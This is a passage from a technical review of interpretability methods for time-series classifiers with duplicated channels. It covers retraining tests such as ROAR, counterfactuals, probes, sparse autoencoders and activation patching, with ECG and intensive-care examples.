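Its predictions on real recordings match those of $f$, and removing both copies has the same effect as removing channel 1 from $f$. This provides a test of whether an explanation method finds a known, equal split.

These wrappers test the explanation method. Testing how training divides a signal between a channel and its copy requires adding the copy to the training data and training new models with several seeds. The joint drop for the original and its copy should stay close to the original's drop in models trained without the copy, but the single drops can vary much more between seeds. In the earlier linear example, one seed gave the two copies weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gave them 0.2 and 0.8. At $(1,1)$, the single drops equal these weights.

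The difference in SHAP values between a channel and its planted copy is a useful baseline for comparing two real overlapping leads. If it is as large as the difference between the leads, the latter is no evidence that one lead carries better information. Since real channels rarely match exactly, the planted copy should include enough noise to make its correlation with the original similar to the correlation between the leads.

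A second planted channel can serve as a negative control. It contains the same kind of signal, but taken from other recordings chosen at random, so it carries no information about the class. Any SHAP value or drop in performance measured for this channel shows how large these numbers can become through overfitting alone. Both controls involve training new models with extra inputs, so they help interpret a map but don't directly explain the original model.

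### Retraining without a channel

A new model trained on the spike data without channel 1 learns to use channel 2 and is right every time. The result is the same whether the original model was $x_1$, which depends completely on channel 1, or one of the other three, because the test doesn't use the original model. If accuracy falls after retraining, the removed channel contained useful information that the others lacked. Retraining is the right test for deciding which sensor to leave off a device, such as whether a heart monitor needs lead V6.

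Retraining also became a way to evaluate attribution maps. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). ROAR replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with an average value, in both the training and test images, and trains a new network from scratch. If the ranking is good, the new network should be much less accurate.

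They argue for retraining on the grounds that a replacement value is neutral only if the network has learned to treat it as neutral. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy was therefore due to the unfamiliarity of the altered images, not to a lack of information in the remaining pixels.

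Hooker and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which contained class information. They ranked the inputs in exactly the wrong order, so the 12 uninformative inputs were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these inputs, but with retraining it stayed the same until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

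The opposite conclusion is more accurate, because the original model does rely on the 12 uninformative inputs. The formula that generates the data adds the same strong noise to all 16 inputs, at different strengths. The best linear model uses the 12 uninformative inputs to cancel that noise, so they are suppressors, and the original model fails without them. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative inputs alone. The test without retraining therefore correctly shows what the original model relies on, while the test with retraining correctly shows that the data can be classified without those 12 inputs.

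Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one being explained, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is gone. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) go further on the first point and argue that a network trained on altered data has no reason to use the same features as the original, so ROAR reveals properties of the dataset, such as its redundancy. They instead add noise when training the original network, as described earlier. This noise covers up to 80% of the signal, but in blocks of one to seven time steps, so removing a whole channel could still produce an input outside the training distribution.

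ECG results show how much the answers to the two questions can differ. The networks that Coppola and colleagues tested lost 12 to 35 points when they received fewer leads without retraining. In a 2021 competition for models trained to work with reduced sets of leads, scores changed by less than 2% between 12 leads and two. The competition covered only 30 conditions and used different models, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of retraining. More leads can still help with other tasks. *Tracing the Heart's Pathways* (2025) reports worse results without the chest leads V1 to V6, which is expected because the limb leads can't reproduce them.

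Researchers still use retraining to evaluate maps. In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) present a classifier that scores each time point of a recording. To compare its scores with those of other methods, they keep only the highest-ranked points, set the rest to zero in both training and test data, and retrain networks of four designs. They repeat this, keeping more points each time, and average the accuracies. On brain recordings, the average was 84.0 for TimeSliver, 83.2 for integrated gradients and 62.7 for a random ranking.

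These scores show that the selected points help other networks identify the class, but not that the network being explained relied on them. The brain and engine recordings in the comparison each have a single channel, so the results also can't show how well the test works with duplicated channels.

The retrained networks may also learn from the mask. The scores refer to the class that the first network predicted, so the positions of the remaining points could reveal that prediction. This could explain why accuracy on the brain recordings fell sharply at the last step, when every point was visible and the positions no longer carried any information. Pandey and colleagues instead interpret the drop as a sign that some stretches count against the correct class. Training a network on the positions alone, without the signal values, would show how much they reveal.

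A better retraining score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished attribution maps for images without using the model or the data, so the processing couldn't add information about the model. The ROAR scores often improved anyway, and blurrier maps tended to score better.

### What would change the prediction?

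A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that gets a different prediction, ideally with as few changes as possible. For the spike detectors, it shows which channels have to change from 1 to 0 so that the model no longer predicts a spike. The model $x_1$ requires a change to channel 1, the OR model requires changes to both channels, and the AND model requires a change to either one. For the average, changing one channel leaves the output at 0.5, on the border between the classes.

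Counterfactuals can therefore show that a model uses one copy as a backup for the other. But a program that returns only one solution may report "channel 1" for both $x_1$ and the AND model, so it must list every smallest set of changes to distinguish them. Unlike an ablation, a counterfactual is computed for a chosen class, so it can show what would change a heart attack diagnosis to a normal result. A drop in output after ablation shows only that the model became less certain.

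In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025) construct counterfactuals for a 12-lead ECG classifier with five diagnostic classes:

1. They select 27 typical recordings from real patients, with the help of SHAP values.
2. For a new ECG, they take the most similar typical recording of the target class and stretch or compress it so that the heartbeats line up.
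3. They copy the parts that differ most from the new ECG into it, starting with 10% of the signal, and add more until the classifier predicts the target class.

The finished counterfactuals still replaced 78% of the signal on average, and only 81% reached the target class. The success rate was 99% for heart attacks but 13% for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. When the heartbeats were not lined up, every counterfactual reached the target class, but 80% of the signal had to change.

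These counterfactuals replace so much of the signal that they provide little evidence of which leads the classifier relies on. The order of the changes is also a problem. The method ranks points by how much the two ECGs differ, with extra weight near the tallest peak of each heartbeat, and uses the classifier only to determine when to stop. A large difference that does not affect the classifier's output can therefore enter the counterfactual before a small one that does.

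The method also chooses which points to replace in each lead independently. If it copies lead III from another patient but keeps leads I and II, the result usually violates III = II − I, even though every piece comes from a real ECG. Replacing all six limb leads together would preserve the identity and produce an ECG that the three limb electrodes could record, but the counterfactual could no longer show which limb lead the classifier uses.

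## Does looking inside the network show which features it learned?

Examining a network's internal states can show that it has encoded a signal, and changing those states can show whether later layers use it. SHAP can't show that a signal is encoded because its values depend only on the network's outputs. But if two channels always carry the same signal, a feature found inside the network may reflect the correlation in the recordings rather than how the network handles each channel. To learn how it handles them, one has to change the channels one at a time and follow each change through the network.

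### Three networks that detect the same spike

A network processes a recording in layers, and the numbers that one layer passes to the next are its hidden state $h$. Take the two sensors that always agree, so that every real recording is $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$. These three small networks all detect the spike:

| Network | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ | $h$ |
| Separate | $(x_1,\,x_2)$ | $\tfrac12(h_1+h_2)$ |
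| Idle copy | $(x_1,\,x_2)$ | $h_1$ |

The merged and separate networks both average the two channels, so they give the same output for every possible input. Neither a SHAP map nor an ablation of the channels can therefore distinguish them. Internally, the merged network has one feature that it reads from both channels, while the separate network has two features that coincide. The idle-copy network encodes channel 2 in its hidden state but doesn't use it.

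### Linear probes and concept vectors

A linear probe tests whether a hidden state contains a particular piece of information. A researcher runs the trained network on labelled recordings, stores the hidden state for each, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from it. If the classifier predicts the label accurately on new recordings, the hidden state contains the information in a form that a linear classifier can use.

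In the example, a probe for "spike in channel 2" is right every time for all three networks, including the one whose output ignores channel 2. It would also work on a network that discarded channel 2, because channel 1 spikes exactly when channel 2 does. The probe therefore shows that the network encodes the spike, but not that it encodes channel 2.

Concept activation vectors add a test of whether the output responds to the concept:

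1. Collect recordings that contain the concept, such as a spike, and others that don't.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of hidden states.
3. Take the direction $v$ in which the classifier's score rises fastest.
4. Calculate the slope of the network's output along that direction, $\nabla_h f\cdot v$.

For the separate network, the hidden states are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the slope is 0.71. The idle-copy network has the same hidden states and therefore the same $v$, and its slope is also 0.71. If the researcher had called the concept "spike in channel 2", the result would suggest that the output responds to channel 2, which is false. Moving along $v$ changes both copies at once, so the slope measures the response to the shared signal.

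### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors require someone to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's hidden states from a few active features at a time:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Here $z$ contains the strength of each feature, and $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary, and each column is the direction that one feature adds to the hidden state. A common version minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths.

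The dictionary usually has more features than the hidden state has dimensions. This is based on the superposition hypothesis, that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions.

Two dictionaries can rebuild the separate network's hidden states exactly. One has a single feature in the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with a strength of 1.41 when there is a spike. The other has one feature for each unit, each with a strength of 1. The first has a smaller penalty, 1.41 instead of 2, so the autoencoder learns one feature that spans both channels. The network keeps the channels separate, and the autoencoder merges them only because they always match in the data.

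### Does the network use what it encodes?

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a particular component of its hidden state. A researcher runs the network on a recording with a spike and on one without, copies the component from the first run into the second, and lets the later layers finish. If the output moves towards the first run's output, the later layers use that component.

In the idle-copy network, copying $h_1$ from the run on $(1,1)$ into the run on $(0,0)$ raises the output from 0 to 1, while copying $h_2$ has no effect. In the separate network, copying either one raises the output by 0.5. Patching therefore shows that the idle-copy network doesn't use $h_2$, which the probe and the concept vector did not show.

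Large networks seldom keep each channel in its own unit, so the researcher has to decide which activations to copy from one run to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) applies activation patching and sparse autoencoders to transformers that classify time series. It tests the effects of individual time steps and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. These tests can show which heads and time steps contribute to a prediction. But a head can combine several channels, so its effect doesn't show which of two copies of a channel supplied the signal.

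Ablating a feature is evidence that the network uses it only if the network's own prediction gets worse. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) report two ablations, only one of which meets this condition. They inserted an autoencoder with 192 features into POYO+, a transformer that predicts what a mouse is seeing from multichannel recordings of its visual cortex. The mice watched gratings drift in one of eight directions. POYO+ identified the direction about 45% of the time, and still more than 40% of the time when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction.

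Switching off the features tuned to one direction mainly lowered accuracy for that direction, so POYO+ was using them. Freeman and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to read the recorded neurons' genetic type from the features, although POYO+ wasn't trained to predict it. After they switched off the features associated with SST neurons, the classifier's accuracy for that type fell from 0.73 to 0.56, and its accuracy for VIP neurons didn't change significantly. This drop in the classifier's accuracy shows where POYO+ encodes cell type, but not whether POYO+ uses cell type to identify the gratings, although Freeman and colleagues describe this result as causal too.

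### Concepts in intensive-care records

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, built an autoencoder for recordings with many channels. Each feature, which they call a concept, has weights on at most three channels when it rebuilds the hidden state. It also has four windows in time, or islands, of the form

$$g(t)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

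where $\mu$ is the centre of the window and $\sigma$ its width. The autoencoder learns 1,280 such concepts from the hidden states of a trained network. A second model then selects 64 islands for each patient, with the aim that these alone reproduce the network's prediction.

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on five networks and two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III (28,626 stays) and MIMIC-IV (46,140 stays). The networks used the first 48 hours of data from up to 135 channels, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and drug doses. They predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days.

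In perturbation tests that replaced each removed measurement with the patient's nearest other value for that channel, the researchers' method scored highest on four of the five networks. On one of these, HyMaTE, it scored 0.097, against 0.062 for the best alternative. On the fifth, STraTS, it scored 0.016, against 0.071. They explain that their method requires a network to keep each channel's information separate, which STraTS doesn't do.

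The result also depends on how the researchers replaced the measurements. Their method came first on four networks when they used the nearest value, on two when they deleted the measurements, and on one, by 0.099 to 0.098, when they used each channel's median. They prefer the nearest value because it keeps the record realistic, which is reasonable.

In a more direct test, the researchers changed the network's internal state for 500 patients by removing concepts from the selected set, then let the network finish its prediction from the rest. Removing the 26 highest-ranked concepts changed the predicted risk of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 chosen at random. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects what the network uses, although it doesn't show that the network treats the channels within a concept as a unit.

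### Do the groups of channels come from the network or the data?

One of the concepts combines a type of insulin with total carbon dioxide and base excess, two blood measurements that usually move together. The researchers labelled it severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They acknowledge that insulin may be included only because diabetic patients often have this condition. The two blood measurements could also be grouped only because they are correlated, as in the spike example.

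Comparisons by Yeo and colleagues suggest that the data determine much of the grouping. When they retrained the autoencoder on the same network with new seeds, 82% of matched concepts shared at least two of their three main channels, compared with 78% to 88% when they trained it on different networks. The groups therefore hardly depend on which network the autoencoder is trained on, and Yeo and colleagues call them "largely data-driven". Which patients activated a concept, and how important it was to the prediction, varied much more between networks.

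Training also penalizes concepts that mix channels from different organ systems, which partly explains why many concepts each match a single system.

A concept's list of channels also doesn't show where its information came from. The network exchanges information between channels before the autoencoder receives the hidden states, so a hidden state stored under one blood measurement can contain the signal of another.

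### Who names the features?

A doctor can't interpret a dictionary of directions until someone names them. Yeo and colleagues had a language model write the names, and four clinicians rated 30 of them from 1 to 5. The clinicians' average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. Their agreement on individual names was only between 0.11 and 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The clinicians saw each concept's main channels, its association with death, and recordings from up to ten patients. They could judge whether the concept's name fitted those recordings, but not whether the network had learned that concept. Judging a SHAP overlay by eye has a similar limitation.

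The concept names also had a large effect on another test. One language model explained individual predictions using either the concepts or ordinary attributions, and a second model compared the explanations. It usually rated the concept-based explanations higher for clinical reasoning, but without the names they no longer had a clear advantage.

Features can get plausible names even when the network is untrained. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights produced features with plausible explanations. Anyone who uses names as evidence of learning should therefore repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network.

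### An autoencoder that never looks inside

*TimeSAE* also uses a sparse autoencoder, but trains it on the recordings. It needs only the outputs of the model it explains, so it can't show what the model encodes internally. Training requires the model to make the same prediction for the autoencoder's rebuilt recording as for the original. Without that requirement, TimeSAE's average precision on a synthetic dataset fell from 0.74 to 0.53.

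To measure faithfulness, the method removes the relevant concepts, rebuilds the recording and measures how much the output changes. With a transformer classifier, the method scored 1.78 on ECGs, just below the best competitor's 1.86, and 2.15 on recordings of physical activity, just above the best competitor's 2.05. Its lead was larger on two forecasting datasets.

When the two channels are exact copies, the autoencoder sees the spike in both or in neither. If it learns the spike as one concept, removing that concept changes $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$, and any model that detects the spike then outputs 0. This is the same result as ablating both channels together, and it doesn't show whether the model needs one particular channel, either one, or both.

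### What autoencoders have found in forecasting models

Two other studies examine forecasting models rather than classifiers. Both use PatchTST, a transformer that processes each channel separately with the same weights. Because it can't combine channels, these studies offer little evidence about how a classifier divides its reliance between duplicate channels.

In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) looked for superposition in a single-layer version of PatchTST on eight standard datasets. If the layer stored many overlapping features, a larger dictionary should have preserved the forecasts much better than a small one. But increasing the dictionary from half to four times the layer's width changed the forecasting error by only 0.214% on average. Making the ten most active features five times as strong changed the forecasts by about 0.031 on standardised data.

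Yıldırım also writes that large parts of the bigger dictionaries stayed inactive. This was true only for the traffic data, where more than half of the features were inactive in three of four settings. On the other seven datasets, at most 7% were inactive. The remaining evidence supports the narrow conclusion that a small network can forecast these series well without strong superposition in the layer examined. Yıldırım suggests that medical recordings such as EEGs and ECGs may be different.

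Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, give the autoencoder one dictionary for all channels and a smaller private one for each channel $c$:

$$\hat h=D^{\text{shared}}z^{\text{shared}}+D_c^{\text{private}}z^{\text{private}}+b .$$

One study replaced PatchTST's hidden states with reconstructions from autoencoders and measured how much the forecasts changed. On three datasets of electricity transformer measurements, the error with the study's own autoencoder was 4.3% to 26.4% lower than with the next-best one, averaged over three seeds. However, the study fine-tuned only its own autoencoder to preserve the forecasts, which may explain part of the advantage.

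The two dictionaries don't resolve the ambiguity between copies. PatchTST uses the same weights for every channel, so two identical channels have identical hidden states and activate the same shared features, whatever the network learned about them. The private dictionaries could still describe those identical states with different features. Liu and Xie acknowledge that an accurate reconstruction can't distinguish a pattern that channels really share from an arbitrary mixture of channels.

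### Does a second autoencoder find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same hidden states, changing only the random seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if the directions that detect them and the directions that rebuild them both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Some features found by only one autoencoder still had accurate explanations, so a feature that is easy to interpret may not appear in the next run.

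Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. They compared only the directions that rebuild the hidden state, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the other two. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Switching off the unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones, even when the researchers switched off four times as many.

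The unstable features also occupied similar regions of the hidden state in different runs, but each autoencoder divided those regions into different directions. This is similar to how a classifier's seed affects the way it splits weight between two copies. Here, though, the variation comes from the autoencoder's seed, so two people examining the same classifier can report different features.

Those results come from language models. In the intensive-care study, Yeo and colleagues retrained both stages of their method with three seeds, and 77% of matched concepts shared at least two of their three main channels. But the strength of matched concepts' responses to the same patients had a correlation of only 0.41. Finding the same main channels after retraining therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept describes the same patients.

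Comparing features' effects on the output is a stricter check than comparing their directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing matched features changes the output in the same way, and recommends reporting how many pairs pass. In DINOv2, an image network, a larger share of pairs passed in later layers.

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) warns that a concept may also be spread over several features or missing from the dictionary. If it is spread over several, switching off one may have no effect because the others carry the same information, just as removing one channel has no effect on a model that computes $x_1$ OR $x_2$.

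### One feature from two channels, or two features?

Real recordings can't distinguish the merged network from the separate one, because in both the hidden states lie on a single line. The following test separates them:

1. Start from $(0,0)$, add a spike to channel 1 only, and record the change in the hidden state, $\Delta_1$.
2. Do the same for channel 2 to get $\Delta_2$.
3. Check whether the two changes point in the same direction.
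4. Run the network on $(1,1)$, remove the part of the hidden state that lies along $\Delta_1$, and let the later layers finish. Repeat with $\Delta_2$.

| Network | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ | Output without $\Delta_1$'s direction | Output without $\Delta_2$'s direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Idle copy | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

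In the merged network, removing the direction that responds to channel 1 also removes channel 2's contribution, because both channels feed the same feature. In the separate network, channel 2 still contributes its half. Removing channel 1 from the input would give 0.5 in both networks, so this difference appears only when we intervene on the hidden state.

With real networks, the test should also start from recordings that contain the signal in both channels. Adding one spike to $(0,0)$ doesn't change the output of a unit that computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$, but removing one from $(1,1)$ does. An OR unit's output changes when the spike is added to $(0,0)$, but not when one is removed from $(1,1)$.

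The two changes, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, will seldom be exactly parallel or at right angles, so the researcher can compare the difference between them with how much $\Delta_1$ varies from one recording to the next. If the difference is no larger than that variation, the test gives no evidence of two features. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ differ clearly but still overlap, removing all of $\Delta_1$'s direction also removes part of $\Delta_2$, so the researcher has to remove channel 1's share while holding channel 2's fixed.

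Like ablating a single channel, the test requires recordings in which the copies differ, and the training data may contain none. The result also applies to only one layer. The separate network has two features in its hidden state but has combined them by the time it produces its output.
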